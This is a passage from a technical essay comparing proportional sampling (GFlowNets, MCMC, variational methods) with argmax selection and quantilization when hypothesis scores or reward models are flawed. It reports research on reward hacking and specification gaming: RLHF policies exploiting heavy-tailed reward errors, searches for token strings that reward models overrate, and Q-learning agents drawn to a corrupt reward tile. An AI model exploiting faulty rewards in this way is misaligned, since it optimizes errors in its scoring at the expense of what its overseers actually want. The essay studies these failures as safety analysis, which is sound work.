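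The drawback is slow mixing, meaning that the walk can take a very long time to get from one mode to another. If every route between two good graphs passes through one that scores a million times lower, the walk takes the downward step about once in a million tries. A GFlowNet builds each sample from scratch, so one sample can come from one mode and the next from another. This requires computation during training, when the network has to learn where the modes are, but each new sample then takes little.

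MCMC's errors shrink as the walk gets longer, but an undertrained GFlowNet keeps producing the wrong proportions however many samples it draws. Critics of MCMC in this literature mention this advantage less often. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes GFlowNets as often much faster at exploring posteriors, but the head-to-head results are mixed. In a test on measurements of 11 proteins, *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* reports that the GFlowNet covered several groups of equivalent graphs, as MCMC did. One MCMC method found a better-scoring group than the GFlowNet, and another found a worse one.

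Variational inference picks a family of distributions that is easy to sample from and tunes its settings to get as close as possible to the posterior, so the results depend on the family. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) gives each possible arrow a separate probability and notes that modelling the arrows jointly would take more computation. Suppose the data show that A and B are connected but not which way the arrow points. The posterior gives A→B and B→A a probability of one-half each. If each arrow is instead sampled separately with probability one-half, a quarter of the samples contain both arrows, which form a loop, and another quarter contain neither.

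More elaborate families have had trouble too. In the protein test, the variational method BCD Nets produced only two different graphs in 1,000 samples. Another variational method, DiBS, produced many graphs with very low scores, and 1.5% of its samples contained a loop. Variational methods are still improving, and *SVI-DAG* (2026) uses a flexible family of distributions that can have several modes and represent how the arrows depend on one another.

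GFlowNets also overlap with variational inference. Malkin and colleagues prove that when a GFlowNet trains on its own samples, reducing the trajectory balance loss is equivalent to minimizing a divergence between distributions over paths, as variational inference does. A GFlowNet can therefore be seen as variational inference with a very flexible family of distributions and the option to train on paths it didn't sample.

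### Sampling causal graphs

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* presents DAG-GFlowNet, a sampler that builds directed acyclic graphs (graphs with arrows and no loops). Five variables allow only 29,281 such graphs, so the paper scores every one to get the exact posterior. On 20 simulated problems with 100 observations each, the sampler's probabilities for individual arrows closely tracked the exact ones.

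For larger graphs, the samples could be compared only with the graph that generated the data. With 20 variables, DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with MCMC and variational methods. With 50, it was still competitive but its results varied more, which the paper suggests was partly because the network was underfitting.

The protein data that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005 became a standard test. The usual reference is the graph of 17 arrows they inferred, though it may be incomplete. A common measure is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen arrow in the reference graph a higher probability than a randomly chosen arrow outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. On 853 observations, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.541 and the six methods compared with it scored between 0.479 and 0.548, so none did much better than chance. The problem was probably the data or the model behind the score, and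 better sampling cannot fix either.

Adding data from experiments in which researchers perturbed the cells helped a great deal. An exact calculation of each arrow's posterior probability, which other researchers published in 2007, scored 0.816, compared with 0.700 for DAG-GFlowNet and 0.665 for MCMC. The gap between 0.816 and 0.700 roughly measures how much imperfect sampling lowers the score on a problem with just 11 variables.

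DAG-GFlowNet is also limited because it needs a formula for the likelihood of a graph averaged over all possible strengths of its arrows, and such formulas exist only for simple models. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) addressed this by using a GFlowNet for the graph and a variational method for the strengths. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, used one GFlowNet for both. It builds the graph and then draws the parameters, which can be the weights of small neural networks. On five-variable problems, its arrow probabilities had a correlation of 0.998 with the exact probabilities, compared with 0.819 for the best competing method.

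The GFlowNet was then applied to data on 61 genes, with 2,628 observations. On new data, the error measure for its fitted models was about a quarter of that for the better of two MCMC methods. On the protein data, that MCMC method did slightly better than the GFlowNet.

Nobody can list all the graphs on 61 genes, so the sampler was checked indirectly. If sampling is proportional, the logarithm of a hypothesis's probability should rise one-for-one with the logarithm of its score. This held approximately for 20 simulated variables and for 100 of the protein measurements. With all 4,200 measurements, the relation was no longer one-for-one, and the sampler underestimated the probabilities of the graphs it produced. The check covers only hypotheses that the sampler produces, so it cannot reveal the ones the sampler misses.

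More data make the posterior more concentrated, and therefore harder to learn. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* explains that adding a single arrow can then raise or lower the score by a huge factor, which the network has to reproduce. Shrinking these differences would make training easier but would change the distribution being sampled. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026), which also uses the protein data, does this by dividing the logarithm of the likelihood by the square root of the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, a graph whose likelihood is 10¹⁰⁰ times that of another with the same number of arrows would be sampled only ten times as often. The samples are therefore more varied than posterior samples and understate how strongly the data favour one graph over another.

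Most successors have stayed at a similar scale. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) compares training methods on graphs with 5 to 13 variables and finds clear differences only at 9 or more. *Causal Discovery in Astrophysics* (2024) studies how supermassive black holes and their galaxies influence each other. It calculates the exact posterior for seven variables, which took a few hours, then trains DAG-GFlowNet on the same data and draws 100,000 graphs from it as a possible way to handle more variables. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses graphs sampled from a DAG-GFlowNet trained on the protein data as the starting point for a procedure that asks experts about individual arrows. This gave better results than the paper's other starting point.

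The network of 61 genes is the largest of these problems. Other neural methods for finding causal graphs have handled more variables, and *CauScale* (2026) tests one on simulated data with 1,000. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists other applications of GFlowNets, including molecules, biological sequences, evolutionary trees and the fine-tuning of language models. The list does not include scientific theories written in ordinary language, which the Scientist AI would have to handle.

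## How much does proportional sampling limit the exploitation of scoring errors?

If a trained sampler returns every hypothesis exactly as often as its learned score requires, any remaining error comes from the score. The total true probability of the overrated hypotheses and how widely the scoring errors vary then matter more than the size of the largest error.

### Errors of limited size

Take a set F of hypotheses that holds a fraction d of the total true score Z, so that a perfect score would give it probability d. Suppose the learned score overrates the members of F by a factor of at most k and does not underrate any hypothesis outside F. The learned scores in F then add up to at most kdZ, and the scores outside F add up to at least (1 − d)Z. The chance of drawing a member of F is its learned total divided by the sum of the two totals, which is largest when F's total is as high as possible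 and the other total is as low as possible. Therefore

P(F) ≤ kd / (1 − d + kd)

In the example with 1,001 hypotheses, the flawed one has d = 0.002 and k = 50, so the bound is 0.1/1.098, or 9.1%. The bound equals the actual chance of sampling the flawed hypothesis because its score has the full 50-fold error and every other score is correct.

The error multiplies the odds of drawing from F by at most k. In the example, a 50-fold error raises the flawed hypothesis's odds from 0.2:99.8 to 10:99.8, and an even chance would take a 499-fold error. Argmax selection has no such limit. With a 39-fold error, the flawed hypothesis scores 7.8 and argmax selection still returns a sound one. With a 41-fold error, it scores 8.2 and argmax selection returns it every time, while the sampler's chance of returning it rises only from 7.2% to 7.6%.

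The denominator is never less than 1, so the chance is also never more than kd. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar limit for statisticians who look at their data before choosing a test. If looking makes any combination of data and test at most k times as likely as it would be if the test were chosen independently of the data, then any bad event, such as a false discovery, becomes at most k times as likely. With k = 50, a statistician who wants a 5% error rate should therefore use a significance level of 0.1%. Similarly, to keep F below 5% of draws when its errors may be 50-fold, its true probability has to be below about 0.1%.

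The bound is looser if the learned score also underrates good hypotheses. If every score may be wrong by a factor of up to k in either direction, the odds of F can grow by a factor of k², because F's total score may rise k-fold while the total for the rest falls k-fold. With k = 50, the flawed hypothesis could then take 83% of the draws. Bayesian statisticians work with scores known only to lie between a lower and an upper limit. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) shows that fixing such limits is equivalent to limiting the ratio of the probabilities of any two hypotheses. An error that multiplies every score by the same amount does no harm, because it leaves those ratios unchanged.

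### Many small errors

Now suppose the flawed hypothesis keeps its true score of 0.2, but the learned score overrates 500 of the 990 weak hypotheses by the same factor of 50, giving each a score of 1 instead of 0.02. These 500 now add up to 500 points, the sound hypotheses to 80, and the other weak ones to 9.8, which with the flawed one's 0.2 makes a total of 590. A draw lands on an overrated hypothesis 84.7% of the time and on a sound one only 13.6% of the time. Argmax selection returns a sound hypothesis every time, because their score of 8 is the highest.

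The bound gives the same 84.7%, since the overrated hypotheses now have d = 0.1 between them instead of 0.002. Proportional sampling is vulnerable to the total of the inflated scores, while argmax selection is vulnerable only to the highest one. The total is harder to control when the space of hypotheses is large. For example, there are quintillions of causal graphs on ten variables. If all but a few are weak, and the weak ones together hold 1% of the true score, overrating them 99-fold gives them half of the draws. None of them would rank near the top, so checking the highest-scoring graphs would not reveal the problem.

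Errors like this can easily be systematic. A scorer that penalizes extra arrows too lightly will overrate nearly every complicated graph, and there are far more complicated graphs than simple ones. A sampler that ignores building orders also favors complicated graphs too much.

### Random errors

Often we don't know which hypotheses the score overrates, so it is more natural to treat the errors as random. Suppose n hypotheses are equally good, and the logarithm of each learned score equals the correct value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

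Sampling in proportion to the score weights each hypothesis by e^x, where x is the error in its log score. The density of the errors is proportional to e^(−x²/2s²), and multiplying this by e^x gives, apart from a constant, e^(−(x − s²)²/2s²). This is the same bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to s², so the sampled hypotheses have an average error of about s².

Argmax selection returns the hypothesis with the largest error. The expected number of errors above x is roughly n·e^(−x²/2s²), which falls to one at x = s√(2 ln n), so the largest error is about that size. This formula slightly overestimates it, giving 5.3s for a million hypotheses when the true average is 4.9s. The table applies both formulas to a million hypotheses and shows in brackets the factor by which the returned hypothesis is typically overrated.

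| s | Error when sampling | Error under argmax selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 (1.3 times) | 2.6 (14 times) |
| 1 | 1 (2.7 times) | 5.3 (190 times) |
| 2 | 4 (55 times) | 10.5 (37,000 times) |
| 3 | 9 (8,100 times) | 15.8 (7 million times) |
| 4 | 16 (8.9 million times) | 21.0 (1.4 billion times) |

Sampling has a large advantage when s is around 1 but loses it as s grows, because s² grows faster than s. The two formulas meet at s = √(2 ln n), which is about 5.3 for a million hypotheses. Past that point, the s² formula gives a larger error than any of the hypotheses has, since the number with errors near s², roughly n·e^(−s²/2), is less than one. The sampler then mostly returns the few hypotheses with the largest errors, much as argmax selection does.

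Physicists know this as the freezing transition of the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced and solved around 1980. In the model, a system has a huge number of states with random energies and occupies each in proportion to a score that depends on its energy and the temperature. *Disordered statistical physics in low dimensions* (2017) finds the transition by counting the states available at each energy and noting where the states run out. *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) restates the result for a sum of m random terms, with a threshold that matches √(2 ln n) when m = n. *Freezing Transitions and Extreme Values* (2012) describes the probability at low s as spreading "more or less democratically" over the states. Even a frozen sampler does not settle on exactly one hypothesis. At the threshold, the top hypothesis typically scores only about three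 times as much as the runner-up, so a few hypotheses share the draws.

When all n hypotheses are equally good, the only harm in returning an overrated one is that its score is far too high. If the hypotheses also differ in quality, and the correct log scores vary normally with standard deviation v, then by the same calculation sampling raises the quality of the returned hypothesis by v² and its error by s². With v = 2 and s = 1, sampling adds 4 to quality and 1 to error, while argmax selection over a million hypotheses adds about 9.4 to quality and about 2.4 to error. Error makes up a fifth of the apparent gain in both cases. Sampling gains less quality and takes on less error, which fits Garrabrant's advice to pick the top score when ordinary noise is the only problem.

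Random errors can also recreate the problem of many small errors. Suppose one sound hypothesis holds 99% of the true score and a million weak ones share the remaining 1%. Random errors with s = 3 multiply the average score by e^(s²/2), or about 90, because the few large overestimates outweigh the many underestimates. With a million weak hypotheses, their total grows by nearly this full factor, from 0.01 to about 0.9. The sound hypothesis has only one error, and if that is zero, its score stays at 0.99 and the sampler returns a weak hypothesis 48% of the time. Argmax selection still returns the sound one, because the highest-scoring weak hypothesis scores only about 0.07.

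### Selection bias and mutual information

Statisticians have studied the same kind of error as selection bias. Someone who tests 2,000 genes for a link with weight loss and reports the strongest correlation will usually find it weaker in a new sample, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a general limit on this bias. If each estimate has noise with standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than a bell curve's, then

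average bias of the chosen estimate ≤ σ√(2I)

The mutual information I between the choice and the estimates measures how much a person could learn about one by seeing the other. It is zero if the choice ignores the estimates. Both results for random errors follow from this formula when the estimates are the log scores and σ = s.

When n hypotheses are equally good, argmax selection depends entirely on the errors. Each hypothesis is equally likely to score highest, so I = ln n, its largest possible value, and the limit is s√(2 ln n). For proportional sampling, I is the average logarithm of how much more likely than 1/n the chosen hypothesis was. Its probability is e^x/(n·e^(s²/2)), so this logarithm is x − s²/2. The average x among returned hypotheses is s², so I = s²/2 and the limit is s², which equals the bias found earlier. Since I cannot exceed ln n, the formula I = s²/2 must fail once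 s passes √(2 ln n), the freezing threshold. Sampling protects only by making the choice depend less on the errors, and this protection ends when the errors are large enough to determine the choice.

Choosing uniformly among the top m₀ of m candidates, the principle behind quantilizers, lowers the limit to σ√(2 ln(m/m₀)). Russo and Zou also simulated proportional sampling with e^(βφ) as the score of an estimate φ, so the chance of picking an estimate grew exponentially with its value. They mixed 1,000 estimates with a real effect into 100,000 with none and chose 100. When the real effects were strong, sampling and picking the top 100 both found almost only real ones, but sampling had much less bias. When the effects were moderate, sampling still had less bias but found fewer real effects. When they were weak, both methods did badly because false positives swamped the real effects.

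They also found that argmax selection is much less biased when one candidate clearly stands out. In another simulation, one of 1,000 estimates had a real effect, and the bias shrank as that effect grew because the choice became more predictable and so depended less on the noise. Similarly, if the data strongly favour one hypothesis, it hardly matters whether a system samples or picks the top score.

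### Errors that add up over the data

An s of 5, which means that scores are typically wrong by a factor of about 150, is not extreme for likelihoods. The log-likelihood of a hypothesis is a sum with one term for each observation, and if a neural network estimates each term, every term has its own error. Russo and Zou note that the noise in an average of N independent observations shrinks as 1/√N. A sum is N times the average, so its noise grows as √N.

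If each term has an error of 0.1, or about 10% in the probability of one observation, s reaches 5.3 after about 2,800 observations. With an error of 0.5 per term, it takes about 110. Datasets of these sizes are common. Researchers test causal-graph samplers on thousands of protein measurements, for example. Those samplers mostly avoid this problem because they use exact formulas for the likelihood. The 2025 Scientist AI design would have the problem, because a trained network would supply the likelihoods of its larger hypotheses.

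True differences between hypotheses also grow in proportion to the number of observations, N, while random error grows only as √N. With a million hypotheses, 2,800 observations and an error of 0.1 per term, random error can put a worse hypothesis on top only if its true log-likelihood is within about 0.01 per observation of the best. With 100 times as many observations, that margin shrinks to about 0.001. So independent errors make the sampler act like argmax selection, but the hypothesis it settles on is increasingly likely to be a good one as the data grows.

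That assurance depends on the errors being independent across observations. A network that scores a type of hypothesis too high or too low will probably err in the same direction every time. The error then grows in proportion to N, just as the true difference does, so extra data no longer helps. An error of 0.1 per observation reaches 5.3 after 53 observations. If the network's bias in favour of a bad hypothesis exceeds that hypothesis's true disadvantage per observation, more data makes the sampler more likely to return it. Raising the inverse temperature also enlarges random errors, since it multiplies every error in the log score.

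### Heavy-tailed errors

The analysis so far assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. Most of the theory without that assumption comes from work on language models, where the usual way to limit the damage from a faulty reward turns out to be proportional sampling.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a network learns from people's judgments to give a reward U to each answer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high rewards. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's distribution π₀. The penalty is a multiple λ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new distribution π makes each answer than the old one did. For any π, the quantity to maximize can be rewritten as

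average U under π − λ·KL(π, π₀) = λ ln Z − λ·KL(π, π*)

where π*(h) = π₀(h)·e^(U(h)/λ)/Z, and Z is the sum of π₀(h)·e^(U(h)/λ) over all h. Z does not depend on π, so, as with the entropy bonus for generative flow networks, the total is highest when π matches its target. That target, π*, draws each item in proportion to e^(U/λ) times its probability under the base distribution. If λ = 1, the base distribution is the prior and U is the log-likelihood, then π* is the Bayesian posterior. Any general weakness of KL-penalized training is therefore a weakness of proportional sampling. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* calls the step from π₀ to π* an exponential tilt. When the reward is the true value V plus an error X, the tilt contains an extra factor e^(X/λ), which is a scoring error.

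Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how well the penalty works when X has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They proved that a distribution can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. In their construction, the chance of a reward above some very high level t is c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward.

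Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base distribution, and take c = 10. At t = 1,000, the construction raises the chance of a reward above t from one in a billion to 1%, with a KL divergence from the base of about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it raises the chance from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, with a divergence of 0.0003, and the average reward still rises by at least 10. If the rewards followed a bell curve, the divergence would grow with t, because rewards that high would be much rarer under the base. When the errors have heavy tails and the true values do not, distributions with high average reward can have almost the same true value as the base. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

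With a finite list of hypotheses, heavy tails make the sampler freeze much sooner. Suppose a million log scores have positive errors that exceed x with probability 1/x³. The largest error will typically be around 100 and the second largest around 79, so the top hypothesis outscores the runner-up by a factor of about e²¹, or a billion, and sampling returns it practically every time. Even an exponential tail, which does not count as heavy, can make the sampler freeze. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with mean b, the returned hypotheses have an average error of b/(1 − b), which is 1 when b = 0.5 and 9 when b = 0.9. When b reaches 1, the average becomes infinite in theory, and in practice the hypotheses with the largest errors dominate the samples. This threshold of 1 does not depend on the number of hypotheses, whereas the threshold for a bell curve rises with it.

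Kwa and colleagues also proved that if X and V are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. Rewards from an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B were roughly normally distributed over 30,000 strings of random tokens, as were Starling 7B-alpha's rewards for 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for token strings that Starling overrated. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

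This is evidence that the reward models of the time were not obviously dangerous in this way, at least on the kind of text the researchers tested. It is weaker evidence about hypotheses, since a scorer for scientific theories would face much stranger inputs. There is a limit to how far a score can overestimate a likelihood, because no hypothesis can give discrete data a probability above 1. But the true likelihood of 1,000 coin tosses under a fair-coin hypothesis is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a score could overestimate it by a factor of about 10³⁰¹ without exceeding that limit. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that rewards over a finite set of texts cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense, but can behave as if they did.

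The researchers also caution against relying on independence, which real errors seem to violate. In their counterexample, the true value V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward is V plus an error, which is normal with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. Yet items with extremely high rewards nearly all come from this middle range, and in the limit their average true value is no better than the base average. The equivalent for hypotheses would be a scorer that is accurate about good theories and erratic about middling ones. Although the reward models the researchers measured had light tails, they suggest that this sort of dependence may explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true quality fall under heavy optimization.

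Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a selector that keeps only items above a high proxy value, in two cases where quality and error can be dependent. If both are normal and quality varies more, raising the threshold always improves quality. With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, quality makes up 80% of a very high proxy value, the same share as in the sampling calculation above. A covariance of +0.5 between quality and error lowers the share to 75%, and a covariance of −0.5 raises it to 87.5%. In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when quality is low. Quality then falls to its minimum as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. To predict the damage reliably from the thickness of the tail, one must therefore also know which hypotheses have the errors.

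*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that Russo and Zou's limit no longer holds for heavy-tailed values. It considers a selector that picks the largest of n such values with a small probability and otherwise picks at random. With a million values that exceed x with probability e^(−√x), and a selector that picks the largest 7% of the time, the mutual information is only 0.74, but the average bias is about 15, more than three standard deviations. As n grows, the bias increases without limit while the information stays bounded.

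Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a reward that they made heavy-tailed by raising it to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. As a proxy for true quality, they used a stronger reward model that played no part in training. Under the KL penalty, quality rose at first and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. With Rényi divergences, which more heavily penalize large increases in the probability of any one answer, quality rose and levelled off. The two penalties differed in the same way when a model searched for nonsense token strings that a reward model overrated. The heavy tails in the first experiment were artificial, and the researchers say that ordinary reward models often look light-tailed on familiar inputs. The second experiment is more worrying because the search itself found the extreme rewards.

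Under a Rényi penalty of order 2, the best solution is to draw each item in proportion to its base probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold. If hypotheses were sampled this way with log scores as rewards, an error of 100 in the log score would count roughly as 100 instead of e¹⁰⁰. However, the resulting distribution would no longer be a posterior, so its probabilities would not have the meaning a Bayesian guardrail requires.

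Theorists still have no comparable guarantee for the ordinary KL penalty. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance limits for a faulty reward model but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and argues for correcting the reward. The same advice applies to hypothesis scores, because sampling changes only how strongly the system acts on them.

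### Bounds for generative flow networks

Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, derived limits for generative flow networks in particular. In this setting the noise adds to the score itself instead of its logarithm. It is small, independent from one hypothesis to the next and zero on average, with standard deviation σ. If a fully trained network learns from the noisy scores, the expected KL divergence between what it samples and what it should sample is at most

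(σ²/2)·(1/R² + M/Z²)

where R is the smallest true score, M the number of hypotheses and Z the sum of the true scores. For the 1,001 hypotheses, R = 0.02 and Z = 100, so the bracket is about 2,500, nearly all of it from the smallest score. With σ = 0.005, a quarter of a weak hypothesis's score, the limit is 0.03, so the sampler would be close to correct. A direct approximate calculation gives about a fifth of that.

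The limit is not very informative when some scores are tiny, as most scores of causal graphs are. Yu's other limits, on the increase in training loss and the number of training examples, are even more sensitive. Both grow with Z²/R⁴, which is more than 60 billion in the same example.

Yu suggests adding a small constant to every score to raise the smallest one. In the example, adding 0.1 raises the smallest score from 0.02 to 0.12 and lowers the limit on the divergence about 36-fold. It also doubles the total score, and nearly all of the increase goes to weak hypotheses, so the chance of drawing a sound one falls from 80% to 40%. The network becomes more robust to noise, but it is trained toward the wrong target. Yu also recommends multiplying all the scores by a constant, which helps only if the noise does not grow with them.

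Yu lists the assumption of independent noise as a limitation of the study. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, add that the training losses in Yu's analysis differ from the usual squared logarithm. They prove that a small value of the usual loss implies accurate sampling if the training examples cover the places where the network is wrong. But they measure accuracy against the scores the network learned from, so zero loss on a faulty score guarantees only that the network samples exactly from the faulty distribution.

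They also cite a 2026 result by Lei and colleagues that requires no randomness. If the two sides of the balance equation differ by a factor of at most e^c on every path, then the sampling probability of any set of hypotheses is wrong by at most 1 − e^(−2c). This limit also covers scoring errors, because a network that has perfectly learned a score with errors of up to a factor of e^c in either direction has the same mismatch relative to the true score. Errors of about 10% (c = 0.1) can shift the probability of any set by at most 18 percentage points. At c = 1, where scores may be wrong by a factor of 2.7, the limit is 86 points, and for 50-fold errors it is 99.96.

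## What does quantilization guarantee that proportional sampling does not?

A quantilizer sets a limit in advance on how much more likely it can make any hypothesis than a starting distribution does, however wrong the scores are. Proportional sampling also has a limit, but that limit depends on the scores, so a large enough error can remove it. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the starting distribution, and for scientific theories it is hard to find one that anybody has reason to trust.

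### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer uses a base distribution B, a score, and a fraction q. It sorts the options by score and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last option only partly fits, it keeps the part of that option's probability that does. It then draws one of the kept options at random, in proportion to the probability kept. At q = 1 this is sampling from B, and as q shrinks towards 0 it becomes picking the highest-scoring option. Taylor's options were actions, and B might be the probability that a human would take each one.

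The base probabilities in the top fraction add up to q, so the quantilizer divides them by q to make them add up to 1. An option in the top fraction therefore has probability B(h)/q, one on the boundary has less, and the others have none. For every option,

Q(h) ≤ B(h)/q

Let c(h) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm from acting on h. Multiplying both sides by c(h) and adding up gives

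Σ Q(h) · c(h) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(h) · c(h)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of sampling from B. At q = 10% the factor is 10, and at q = 1% it is 100. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even if the score is badly wrong and the cost is one nobody thought of.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee gets a higher average score. To meet the bound for every possible cost, a rule has to meet it when the whole cost falls on a single option, so it cannot give any option h more probability than B(h)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest average score under that cap because it gives the top-ranked option as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

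### The example with 1,001 hypotheses

Suppose the base distribution gives each of the 1,001 hypotheses the same probability and q is 1%. The top 1% then contains 10.01 hypotheses. The flawed one ranks first, with its learned score of 10, and sound ones make up the other 9.01. The quantilizer returns the flawed hypothesis (1/1,001)/0.01 = 10.0% of the time and a sound one 90.0% of the time.

| Method | Flawed | Sound | Weak |
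|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 89.0% |
| Proportional sampling | 9.1% | 72.9% | 18.0% |

The size of the error does not change how often the quantilizer returns the flawed hypothesis. If the learned score overrated that hypothesis by a factor of a million instead of 50, the 1% quantilizer would still return it 10.0% of the time, but proportional sampling would return it 99.95% of the time.

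Ranking also helps against many small errors. When the learned score raised 500 weak hypotheses from 0.02 to 1, proportional sampling found a sound one in only 13.6% of draws. The 1% quantilizer finds one 99.9% of the time, because the ten sound hypotheses still rank highest. But if the errors had lifted all 500 above 8, the quantilizer would return only weak hypotheses. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits their probability only to 100 times their share of the base distribution, which is one-half, and that limit is more than 1.

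The quantilizer does well at q = 1% because the sound hypotheses happen to make up about 1% of the total. At q = 10% it mostly returns weak hypotheses, and at q = 0.1% it is almost the same as argmax selection. It would be hard to choose q without already knowing roughly how many sound hypotheses there were.

### Proportional sampling has a limit too

A proportional sampler that starts from B draws h with probability B(h) times its score, divided by the average score under B. It can therefore raise the probability of an option by at most a factor of

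highest score / average score under B

The cost bound follows as before, with this ratio in place of 1/q. In the example, the highest learned score is 10 and the average is 109.8/1,001, or about 0.11, so the ratio is 91, which gives the same protection as a quantilizer with q = 1.1%. If the flawed hypothesis were overrated 1,000-fold, the ratio would be 668. If it were overrated a million-fold, the ratio would be 1,000.5, close to the 1,001 at which a single hypothesis could take every draw.

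With q set to give both methods the same limit, a ratio of 91, each returns the flawed hypothesis 9.1% of the time. But the quantilizer finds a sound one 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.9% for proportional sampling. The quantilizer's average learned score is also higher, at 8.2 versus 6.7.

Proportional sampling is the best rule under a different constraint, a limit on the KL divergence from the base. Because that divergence is an average of logarithms, it can stay small even when a tiny probability increases enormously. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues, the chance of an extreme reward rises from one in a billion to 1% with a divergence of only 0.15. A 1% quantilizer could raise that chance to one in ten million at most. The quantilizer limits the largest relative increase in any probability instead of the average, which makes it the extreme case of the Rényi penalties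 that Zhang and colleagues tested.

As with those penalties, the drawback of quantilization is that its draws are no longer samples from the posterior. Two hypotheses in the top fraction with equal base probability are drawn equally often, even if one explains the data a million times better.

### Where the guarantee stops

The cost in Taylor's theorem can never be negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without that assumption. He splits an option's true value into its score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose the hidden part of the base distribution's options is no worse than −k on average, and no option has a hidden part above c. Then

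true value under the quantilizer ≥ its average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

The last term covers options that the score underrates. Suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to two options, one with a hidden gain of a million and one with a hidden loss of a million, so it breaks even on average. If the score ranks the losing option slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 50% always picks that option and loses a million.

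Carey proves that if hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either argmax selection or the base distribution, never from anything in between. If neither is limited, only the base distribution has any guarantee.

Taylor's bound covers the harm from acting on a false theory, because that harm is never negative. It does not cover a cost that measures the net value of research, because that cost is negative when research succeeds. A score may underrate the theories that turn out to be breakthroughs, and a quantilizer that drops them keeps the base distribution's failures but loses its successes.

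Repeated use is another weakness, which MIRI mentions in its summary. Suppose a system draws two hypotheses independently with q = 1%, and harm comes only from one particular pair, such as two theories that together make an unsafe experiment look safe. Each can be 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the pair can be 10,000 times as likely. If the harm requires three particular hypotheses, the factor can reach a million. If each hypothesis does its harm separately and the harms add up, the factor stays at 100. The system could also keep it at 100 by ranking whole pairs and drawing from the top 1% of them, but then it would have to plan all its draws together.

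### Experiments with faulty rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that see a false reward in some states of their environment. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then goes to a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. It uses this threshold instead of a fixed top fraction.

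Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and at least 3.2% of states have a reward above 0.968. Even if every corrupt state is above 0.968, corrupt states make up no more than about 3.2% of the states above that threshold. The quantilizing agent's expected true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize reward can lose nearly all of the available true reward.

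They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reward-maximizing method. The softmax version chooses actions at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with their estimated value.

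| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
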